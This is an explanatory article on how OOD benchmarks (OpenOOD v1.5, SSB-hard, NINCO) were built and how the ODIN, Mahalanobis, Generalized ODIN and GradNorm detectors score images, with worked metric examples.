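# How gradient-based and perturbation-based out-of-distribution detectors perform on near-distribution benchmarks

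## What is a near-distribution test, and how were the current ones built?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input lies outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. In image classification, an image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the model's fixed list of classes, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The last layer of an ordinary classifier turns any input into probabilities over the listed classes that sum to one, so the classifier has no way to reject an image. A detector is an extra rule that computes a number from the network and uses it to accept or flag the image. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its training.

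An OOD test set is called near-OOD if it has a lot in common with the training data and far-OOD if it has little. For example, suppose a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. A photograph of a porcupine from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, would be near-OOD. It shows a furry animal in a small colour photograph, much like many of the training images, and the classifier may well put most of its probability on *cat*. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a set of grey-scale scans of single numerals, would be far-OOD, because nothing in CIFAR-10 looks like it. A detector should flag both images.

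The distinction between near and far sets matters because detectors have mostly earned their reputations on far ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that supplies most of the comparable figures, places most of the test sets from the earlier literature in its far group. Detectors that take a gradient of the network, or that alter the image slightly and measure how the network's confidence changes, do well on many far sets and much worse on near ones. There are three possible explanations: unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes are hard to tell from them, far sets are easy to detect by their visual style, or the near sets contain mistakes. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how people chose the images.

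### Scores, thresholds and the two usual measures

Zhang and colleagues define a detector by a score S(x) and a threshold λ. The detector flags image x when S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise, so a high score marks an unfamiliar image. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses high scores for familiar images instead. Either convention works if it is applied consistently.

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. It is written S(x) = max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) is the probability for class k, and higher scores mean the image looks more familiar. Confidence is lower on average for images of unknown classes, but standard classifiers are often overconfident on them, and much of the research consists of attempts to improve on MSP.

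To see how people grade a score, suppose MSP gives five CIFAR-10 test images the values 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.62, and gives five CIFAR-100 images the values 0.95, 0.71, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.30. The two sets of values overlap, so no threshold separates them.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID image. On a small set, one can find it by counting correctly ordered pairs, of which five ID and five OOD images allow at most 25. The OOD image at 0.95 has lower confidence than two of the ID images (0.99 and 0.97), the one at 0.71 has lower confidence than four, and the other three have lower confidence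 than all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the score tends to rank OOD images as less unusual than ID images.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. A lower value is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 0.62. Two of the five OOD images, at 0.95 and 0.71, score at or above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%.

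FPR@95 depends heavily on the few ID images the classifier is least sure about. If the lowest-scoring ID image in the example scored 0.75 instead of 0.62, FPR@95 would fall by half, to 20%, because the OOD image at 0.71 would no longer be accepted. AUROC would rise from 84% to 88%. Real test sets have thousands of images, so no single image matters this much, but FPR@95 still depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still accept most OOD images at the 95% setting.

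Papers differ on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID images as positive, as do Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose false positives are OOD images wrongly accepted. Version 1.5 treats OOD images as positive. Read literally, its FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the original toy set, catching all five OOD images means flagging every image that scores 0.95 or below, which includes three of the five ID images. FPR@95 is therefore 60% under this convention and 40% under the other. AUROC is 84% under both, because reversing both the labels and the scale does not change which pairs are ranked correctly. This is one reason to prefer AUROC when comparing results across papers. Below, FPR@95 means the share of OOD images accepted unless otherwise noted.

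The maximum logit score (MLS) is closely related to MSP. It is the largest of the logits, which are the raw outputs of the classifier's last layer before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued for MLS in *Open-Set Recognition*, saying that images of unknown classes tend to produce shorter feature vectors inside the network and that the softmax discards most of this information. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a top probability above 99.99%. Doubling the length of the feature vector changes the logits to 20, 0 and 0, ignoring the layer's constant terms. This doubles MLS but barely changes MSP, which was already close to 100%.

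Vaze and colleagues found that replacing MSP with MLS raised AUROC by between 0.3 and 3.5 points on six small benchmarks for open-set recognition, a task that combines classifying the known classes with flagging unknown ones. Training the classifier better while keeping MSP raised AUROC far more, from the previously reported 67.7% to 90.1% on a benchmark with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown. A new detector can therefore seem better than others only because it was tested on a better classifier. OpenOOD v1.5 guards against this by running all its post-hoc methods on the same trained networks.

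### Two ways an image can differ

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) gives the usual definitions. A semantic shift is a difference in labels between training and test, as when a classifier trained on ten other kinds of object is given a porcupine. A covariate shift is a difference in the distribution of features such as image style. A blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog has undergone only a covariate shift, because its label is still "dog".

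OpenOOD v1.5 counts only semantic shift, so an image is OOD if its true label lies outside the training labels. A blurred photo of a dog is still in-distribution for a model trained on dogs and cars, because a person sorting the photos would not set it aside as unknown. Zhang and colleagues also give a more general definition. Roughly, one joint distribution of images and labels is OOD with respect to another if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the other has almost none. Because the definition includes labels, two distributions can meet it even when their images look much alike and are hard to separate.

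Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" differently, though. Vaze and colleagues use it for every form of shift, including changes in low-level features, and reserve "open-set recognition" for semantic novelty. They wanted benchmarks for semantic novelty alone, because many existing tests mixed the two shifts. In *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs. An "unseen" image could be a bird or pure Gaussian noise, they write, and most benchmarks did not make clear which kind of novelty they tested.

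The opening example has the same ambiguity. The porcupine differs from the CIFAR-10 images mainly in its class, while the digit also differs in colour, background, texture and how the image was made. A detector that responds only to visual style would flag the digit correctly without being sensitive to new classes. It would miss the porcupine and wrongly flag the blurred dog, which belongs to an ID class. OpenOOD v1.5 has separate "full-spectrum" benchmarks that add such altered ID images to the test.

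### How OpenOOD v1.5 sorts its test sets

Before OpenOOD, researchers largely picked their own test sets. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. A common approach in open-set recognition was to split one dataset by class, with six CIFAR-10 classes for training and the other four as unknowns. This keeps image style constant but makes the problem very small. OpenOOD keeps the training dataset whole and uses other datasets as OOD data. According to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the public leaderboard opened in June 2023 together with version 1.5, with four standard benchmarks and two full-spectrum ones.

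| Training classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the two CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by content. The near sets show specific objects, as CIFAR does. The far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), street-view house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). They differ from CIFAR in both meaning and low-level image statistics. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the OpenOOD team removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

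ImageNet-1K is much larger, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to experiment with, and it uses the same OOD sets as the full version. The far group consists of Textures again, plant photographs from the website iNaturalist, and OpenImage-O, which contains images from the Open Images collection that human labellers judged to contain no ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the iNaturalist set has 10,000 images of 110 plant species and that OpenImage-O has 17,632 images.

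Each near group contains one set from the same source as the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from the larger Tiny Images collection, so the covariate shift between them is about as small as it can be. SSB-hard comes from the wider ImageNet database. The other near set in each group comes from a different source. Tiny ImageNet is a sample of ImageNet, and NINCO draws on a range of collections, nearly all of them outside ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues describe the covariate shift in their near groups as low, which is fair for only one of the two sets in each group. Averaging over the group makes it impossible to separate a detector's failure on new classes from its reaction to a new source. OpenOOD's headline near figure is an average that weights each set equally, so NINCO's 5,879 images count for as much as the 49,000 in SSB-hard.

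### SSB-hard: distance in a dictionary

SSB-hard is the difficult half of the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Vaze and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full ImageNet database. It has roughly 11,000 classes, including all 1,000 from ImageNet-1K. They used the remaining classes as candidate OOD classes.

Vaze and colleagues used WordNet to decide which candidate classes lie close to the training classes. WordNet is a lexical database that supplies ImageNet's class names and arranges nouns in a tree of increasingly general terms. For example, "elephant" comes under "placental", followed by "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. For each candidate, Vaze and colleagues added up its distances to all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They then sorted the candidates by this total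 and took two sets of 1,000 classes as an "Easy" and a "Hard" split. Each split has 50 images per class, or 50,000 in total. The copy in OpenOOD v1.5 has 980 classes and 49,000 images, which is consistent with the loss of 20 whole classes.

SSB-hard classes were chosen by adding up their distances to all the training classes, so they are close to ImageNet as a whole but not necessarily to any one class that a classifier might confuse them with. Suppose there are four training classes. A candidate 2 steps from one of them and 12 steps from each of the others has a total distance of 38, while a candidate 8 steps from all four has a total of 32. The second ranks as closer, even though only the first has a near twin in the training set. For the smaller parts of the benchmark, which cover birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues used a different rule, closer to the everyday sense of a lookalike.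 Each bird species has a profile of 312 visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, and a species counts as hard if its profile resembles that of any training species.

The Hard ImageNet split is harder than the Easy one, as intended. With a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, MLS reached an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy split and 72.8% on the Hard one. ARPL+, a method that changes the training, dropped from 79.3% to 74.0%. When Vaze and colleagues drew unseen classes at random, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, so the choice of classes matters far more than their number. Because they fixed the splits by WordNet distance, sorting by results did not produce the gap of five to six points. The gap is still much smaller than one might expect from splits at opposite ends of a ranking, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found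 images of ImageNet-1K classes in both splits.

### NINCO: images checked one at a time

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples from the test sets then in use for ImageNet and found that many of the supposedly OOD images showed an ImageNet class, a fault known as ID contamination. They concluded that automatic filtering could not fix this, since a filter good enough to find every such image would already have solved the detection problem. So they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand, with 5,879 images in 64 classes.

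For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. An ImageNet class often has several synonyms with slightly different meanings, and a NINCO class must not fit any of them. The orangutan class, for instance, lists both *Pongo pygmaeus*, which covers only the Bornean species, and plain "orangutan", so they also ruled out photographs of the Sumatran species. The northern elephant seal is allowed because it is not a sea lion (sea lions have external ears).

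Of the 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a collection of iNaturalist photographs, and seven from Food-101, a collection of pictures of dishes. Another eleven come from Places, Caltech-101 and a collection of nursing-home objects, one comes from ImageNet-21K, and the remaining ten are new downloads from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image themselves, whereas earlier projects had often used paid labellers or students. Because nobody can remember all thousand ImageNet classes, they displayed each image beside the five that a vision transformer, another common type of network, rated most likely. They discarded an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the object named by the label was missing, as in the many iNaturalist pictures of tracks and remains.

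Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that there is no way to draw a random sample from all the concepts a classifier might encounter, so they deliberately chose NINCO's classes to be varied and challenging. The classes include the Galápagos fur seal, which networks confuse with ImageNet's *sea lion*, and the doughnut, which they confuse with *bagel*. NINCO therefore contains close pairs, which SSB-hard's summed distances do not guarantee, but its images lack the common source that SSB-hard's have. Its results measure performance on 64 chosen classes rather than on unknown objects in general, so Bitterwolf and colleagues advise reporting them class by class as well as on average.

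### Tuning and repeated training

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, such as the size of the nudge applied to the image. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, two 2018 methods that both nudge the input, were originally tuned using the OOD test images themselves. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting figures overoptimistic. In version 1.5, the software searches for the setting with the best AUROC on separate validation images, both ID and OOD, before running the detector on the test sets.

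For the CIFAR benchmarks, the validation data consist of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. For ImageNet-1K, they consist of 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The validation and test data are properly separated in both cases, but Tiny ImageNet is a near set for CIFAR, whereas OpenImage-O belongs to ImageNet's far group. Detectors with adjustable settings are therefore tuned on easier images before they take the near test on ImageNet. It is unclear how much this lowers their performance on SSB-hard and NINCO. It cannot affect MSP and MLS, which have no settings to tune.

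Chance in training is another source of error. Two networks trained by the same recipe from different random starting points end up with somewhat different weights, so detectors built on them get different scores. OpenOOD version 1.5 trains its CIFAR and ImageNet-200 networks three times and reports the mean and standard deviation, whereas the first version relied on a single run. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 0.25 points for MSP and 1.85 points for ODIN, so a one-point lead over ODIN there would mean little. For post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K, the largest benchmark, OpenOOD uses one publicly available pre-trained network of each type, so there is no estimate of how much small differences between methods would change with retraining.

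### What "near" means on ImageNet

The two CIFAR benchmarks divide OOD datasets into near and far groups by image content. Zhang and colleagues could not do the same for ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes include animals, food, tools and vehicles, so they found it hard to say what content would count as distant. They instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, putting the difficult ones in the near group and the easy ones in the far group.

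On ImageNet, therefore, near-OOD images are harder to detect partly by construction. If detectors had done badly on the iNaturalist plants, the plants would have been classed as near-OOD. OpenImage-O, which consists of everyday photographs, might well have counted as near under a rule based on content. Zhang and colleagues say the large AUROC gap between the groups shows that they differ in difficulty, but they had formed the groups by difficulty.

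In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used "near" in yet another sense, for datasets with only a semantic shift, and "far" for datasets that also had an obvious covariate shift. Their far group for ImageNet contained Textures, MNIST and SVHN, but not iNaturalist or OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 counts as far. So near-OOD and far-OOD figures for ImageNet are not comparable between the two versions.

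The circularity is only partial. Vaze and colleagues had already picked the SSB-hard classes by their place in WordNet, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had picked NINCO's by judgement, so neither set was chosen only because detectors failed on it. Sorting the sets by difficulty determines which group scores lower overall, but not how wide the gap is or which detectors' scores fall furthest. Comparisons between detectors on the same images are also unaffected. But a low score on a near-OOD set for ImageNet is not by itself evidence that similar classes are hard to tell apart, because "near" there is defined by low detector scores.

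On CIFAR, test sets are grouped as near or far by their content, so the near sets are not necessarily harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, MSP does worse on the near sets, as expected, with an average AUROC of 88.03% against 90.73% on the far sets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the order reverses, and MSP averages 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far sets, which consist of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

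## How do gradient and perturbation detectors score an image?

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as each of many other numbers changes. Training a neural network uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the error. Gradient-based detectors compute a gradient after training, for one test image at a time, and leave the weights unchanged. ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and Generalized ODIN differentiate with respect to the pixels and use the result to alter the image slightly before scoring it. GradNorm differentiates with respect to the weights and uses the size of the gradient as the score. In all four, a higher score means a more familiar image.

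### ODIN's temperature and input step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built ODIN by making two changes to MSP (the conference version followed in 2018). They divide every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. If f_i(x) is the logit for class i and there are N classes, the probability of class i becomes

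S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

Training uses a temperature of T = 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and at ODIN's usual setting of T = 1000 they are all very close to 1/N.

The other change is input preprocessing, a small step on the image itself:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T)).

Here ŷ is the class the network predicts, ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value in the image moves up or down by ε, whichever way raises the top probability. The score is the network's top probability for the altered image at temperature T. Computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

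ODIN's perturbation step reverses the method behind adversarial examples. That method alters an image, often invisibly, to lower the probability of the correct class until the network makes a mistake. ODIN alters the image to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it does not need to know the correct class.

Raising the confidence of every image helps only if familiar images gain more than unfamiliar ones. For a small step,

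log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε · ‖∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An image gains in proportion to the size of its gradient. With ε = 0.002, an image whose gradient has norm 50 gains 0.10 and one whose gradient has norm 20 gains 0.04, so the step would separate them even if they started level. On a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that the ID images tended to have larger gradients than most of their OOD images, even among images with the same softmax score. This is an observation about the sets they tried. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a porcupine will have a smaller gradient than a cat.

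### What is left of the softmax at high temperature

At T = 1000 the softmax does very little. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(f_ŷ/T), which gives

S_ŷ = 1 / Σ_i exp((f_i − f_ŷ)/T).

When T is much larger than the differences between the logits, each exponential is approximately 1 + (f_i − f_ŷ)/T. The sum is then approximately N · [1 − (f_ŷ − f̄)/T], where f̄ is the mean of all N logits, so

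S_ŷ ≈ (1/N) · [1 + (f_ŷ − f̄)/T].

Because the number of classes N and the temperature T are the same for every image, ODIN without the input step ranks images at high temperature by the top logit minus the mean logit. Liang and colleagues write the leading term as the average gap between the top logit and each of the others, which differs only by the constant factor N/(N − 1). They also prove that the detection error approaches a fixed value as T grows, and in their experiments raising T above about 100 made almost no difference.

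This ranking can reverse the one MSP gives. Suppose a four-class network produces logits of 10, 8 (for *cat*), 0 and −2 for a photograph of a dog, and logits of 5, 1, 1 and 1 for an unfamiliar object. MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.95 for the object, so the object scores as more familiar. The top logit minus the mean is 6 for the dog and 3 for the object, and at T = 1000 the softmax scores are 0.2515 and 0.2508, so the dog correctly scores higher. Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of a high temperature in much the same way. A dog resembles a cat but not a truck, so the logits below its top one are widely spread, and at T = 1 the high *cat* logit lowers its softmax score.

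MLS also ranks these two images correctly, at 10 against 5, without using a gradient or a temperature. It differs from high-temperature ODIN only in not subtracting the mean logit. That subtraction matters little in an ordinary classifier because the mean logit varies little from image to image. The training loss changes the last layer's weights by amounts that cancel out across the classes, so the sum of the class weight vectors changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero during training. If ODIN beats MSP, the reason may be that logits work better than probabilities, so measuring the value of the input step requires a comparison with MLS or with ODIN at ε = 0.

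Evidence on the step alone is mixed. With T set to 1000, Liang and colleagues found that the step brought a large further improvement on most of their test sets, but for cropped LSUN images (scenes such as bedrooms and churches) the best step size for their CIFAR-10 networks was zero. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) judges that temperature scaling generally helps more than the step. Huang, Geng and Li (*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, 2021) found that the step brought no improvement on ImageNet and set ε to zero, so the version of ODIN they compare with their own method uses no gradient.

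ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation both act on the softmax score S_ŷ. The gradient of log S_ŷ is 1/T times the difference between the top logit's gradient and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. At high temperature the weights are nearly equal, so the perturbation step increases the top logit minus the mean logit. At T = 1, a very confident prediction puts almost all the weight on the top class, so the two gradients nearly cancel. The step then barely raises the score of a confident ID image, which is a reason to combine it with a high temperature.

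### The Mahalanobis detector

A softmax classifier can be very confident about an image far from all the training data if the image falls well to one side of the boundary between two classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure the image's distance from the training data instead. Their method is now usually called MDS, the Mahalanobis distance score.

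Let φ(x) be the feature vector that the network computes for image x just before its last layer. For each class c, MDS stores the mean feature vector μ_c of the training images. It also stores one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

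The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ scales distance relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 10 along another, an image 5 units from the mean has a squared distance of 25 if it lies along the narrow direction and 0.25 if it lies along the wide one. This amounts to modelling the classes as Gaussian clouds that all have the same shape.

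Lee and colleagues justify the model on the grounds that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This doesn't imply that a softmax classifier's features are Gaussian, since the classifier can work well when they are not, and they claim only that trained features "might" be. To check the model, they classified test images by the nearest class mean under this distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. That result supports where the model places the means of known classes, but it doesn't test where the features of unknown classes fall.

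MDS then adds an input step like ODIN's, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises M(x). It repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, each with its own means, covariance and input step, and sums the layer scores with weights α_ℓ. Lee and colleagues set the weights by training a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD set in question.

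These additions account for more than half of the improvement over MSP in the paper's breakdown for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. AUROC is 89.9% for MSP, 93.9% for the distance alone, and 96.7% for ODIN. Adding the input step to the distance score raises it to 98.3%, combining layers without the input step raises it to 98.4%, and doing both raises it to 99.1%. The name MDS can refer to the bare distance or to the full method, so readers need to check which version a benchmark used.

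Lee and colleagues found that, in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, scores from early layers often detected LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images better than scores from the final features. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, so their scores can detect images that look different from the training photographs. There is much less reason to expect them to detect a new kind of animal photographed in the same way.

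### Generalized ODIN's split confidence

Fitting the step size or the layer weights to OOD images assumes that one knows what kind of unfamiliar image will turn up. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, set out to remove this requirement. They start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the image belongs to one of its classes. If d_in stands for "the image is in-distribution", the rule for conditional probability gives

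p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x).

In the paper's example, an unfamiliar image has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a member of a particular class. The classifier's output for that class is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which suggests high confidence. The numerator, 0.09, would have been a much better indication that the image was unfamiliar.

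They build the network's last layer to imitate this fraction. Each logit becomes f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), where h_i is a score for class i and g is a single number between 0 and 1 computed from the features. At test time the detector uses the largest h_i (or, in some experiments, g) as its score instead of the quotient. Hsu and colleagues tried three forms of h_i: the standard inner product between the features and a class weight vector, the negative squared distance between them, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine version, DeConf-C, was the most robust. Unlike MLS, it doesn't use the length of the feature vector, because a cosine depends only on the angle.

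The divisor g works like a temperature that the network computes separately for each image. No training image is labelled as OOD, so training does not force g to equal the probability of being in-distribution. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure only encourages this behaviour. On CIFAR-100, the inner-product version and the scores based on g did poorly until they added stronger regularisation. Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc detector, because its new last layer has to be part of training. The cosine version also reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%.

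The method's rule for choosing the input step needs no retraining and works with other scores too. It tries six values of ε and keeps the one that gives the highest total score on held-out ID images:

ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̂), summed over the ID validation images,

where x̂ is the image after the step. The argument is that ID images gain more from the step than OOD images, so a step that gives them a large gain should also open a gap. But the rule never looks at the OOD side. If a lookalike class gains as much as the training classes do, the rule will choose the same ε and the gap will not widen. With ODIN's score and ε chosen this way, Hsu and colleagues recorded a lower AUROC than plain MSP on five of eight test sets for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

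### GradNorm as a product of two numbers

GradNorm leaves the image alone. Huang and colleagues compare the network's prediction with a uniform one, which gives every class the probability 1/N. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = −(1/N) Σ_j log p_j − log N.

GradNorm measures the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the network's softmax output. It scores an image by the L1 norm of this divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. In-distribution (ID) images should score higher because the network's predictions for them are usually further from uniform.

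For the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. Raising logit j slightly changes D at the rate p_j − 1/N. The weight w_kj multiplies feature φ_k and adds the result to logit j, so the derivative of D with respect to that weight is φ_k · (p_j − 1/N). Adding up the absolute values over all features k and all classes j gives

GradNorm(x) = (Σ_k |φ_k|) × (Σ_j |p_j − 1/N|).

The GradNorm score is the L1 norm of the feature vector multiplied by the L1 distance between the predicted class distribution and the uniform distribution. Huang and colleagues derive the same product with slightly different constants. Both factors can be computed from a forward pass, so GradNorm does not require backpropagation.

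In a network with four classes, the uniform prediction is 0.25 for each class. A prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) differs from it by 0.65, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23, or 1.30 in total. Multiplying this by a feature norm of 100 gives a score of 130. A less certain prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05) differs by 0.45, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, or 0.90 in total, and scores 90 with the same feature norm. With a feature norm of 145, however, it scores 130.5, slightly more than the confident prediction. An unfamiliar object that strongly activates the network's features can therefore score as high as a familiar one, even when the prediction is uncertain.

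With many classes, GradNorm's output factor barely changes when a network splits its probability evenly between two classes instead of putting it all on one. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the distance from uniform falls from 1.998 to 1.996, or about 0.1%, while MSP falls from 1 to 0.5. If a network splits its probability between *bagel* and one other class for an image of a doughnut, GradNorm therefore depends on the feature norm to flag the image. The output factor does fall noticeably when the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of classes.

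The product also explains why the uniform target matters. If the target is instead the predicted class, as in ordinary training, the output factor becomes 2(1 − p_ŷ), which is small for confident predictions. ID images tend to have large feature norms and confident predictions, so the feature factor raises their scores while the output factor lowers them. Huang and colleagues tested this variant with its sign reversed, and the uniform target's FPR@95 was 48 points lower on SUN, a scene dataset.

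The other GradNorm experiments use a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K and average over four OOD sets. The feature norm alone has an AUROC of 74.7%, the output factor alone 81.7%, and their product, which is GradNorm, 86.3%. Changing the temperature confirms the formula. At T = 0.0625 the model puts almost all the probability on one class for nearly every image, so the output factor barely varies between images and GradNorm's AUROC drops to 74.7%, the same as the feature norm alone.

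GradNorm's performance depends heavily on the choice of norm. Averaged over the four sets, the L1 norm reaches 86.3%, while the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) reaches only 79.0%, slightly below MSP. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher norms give too much weight to the largest entries. An exponent of 0.8 does better than L1 on Textures (92.1% against 81.1%) but worse on iNaturalist (82.7% against 90.3%). The paper describes GradNorm as free of hyperparameters, but it justifies the L1 norm, the last layer and T = 1 using averages over the same four sets that supply its main result.

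GradNorm performed worse on wider networks. Among five networks of one family, average AUROC was 84.2% for a 50-layer network of standard width and 84.6% for a 101-layer one. Tripling the width lowered these figures to 81.9% and 78.9%. (The main results give 86.3% for the standard-width 101-layer network, a difference the paper does not explain.) Huang and colleagues suggest that having too many parameters makes ID and OOD gradients harder to tell apart. They do not report MSP for the larger networks, so it is unclear whether GradNorm lost its advantage over MSP or detection in general became harder.

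### What the original papers tested

| Detector | Training data | OOD sets in the main comparison | An example of the reported AUROC, MSP → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (each cropped and shrunk), iSUN, two kinds of random noise | 95.3% → 99.1% (CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet) |
| MDS | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN; CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifier | 89.9% → 99.1% (CIFAR-10 against SVHN) |
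| Generalized ODIN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ODIN's seven sets and SVHN | 78.2% → 98.7% (CIFAR-100 against shrunk LSUN) |
| GradNorm | ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | 79.3% → 86.3% (mean of the four sets) |

Almost all of these sets are far-OOD. SVHN, Textures and iNaturalist are in OpenOOD's far groups, and LSUN, iSUN, SUN and Places consist of scenes, like Places365, which is also in a far group. Tiny ImageNet is a near set for CIFAR, but the older papers used different versions of it, in which the images were either cropped to small patches or shrunk in a way that left resizing artifacts.

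Figures from different papers are not comparable, even for the same pair of datasets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against shrunk LSUN images, Liang and colleagues report 70.6% for MSP and 91.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues report 70.8% for MSP and 85.5% for ODIN, and Hsu and colleagues, using their own choice of step size, report 78.2% and 93.0%. The ODIN figures differ by up to 7.5 points, which is more than GradNorm's average lead over MSP on ImageNet.

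Even some far sets were difficult for these detectors. In a test on CIFAR with a small ResNet, GradNorm reached 99.9% against cropped LSUN images but did worse than MSP against Places365 (85.2% against 86.0% for CIFAR-10, and 66.0% against 69.1% for CIFAR-100). On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues measured an average of only 62.0% for MDS, and 46.3% on the iNaturalist plants, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the Gaussian model works poorly with a thousand classes. On a different network, a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's lead over the energy score (a smoothed version of the largest logit) shrank to less than a point, with 88.1% against 87.3%.

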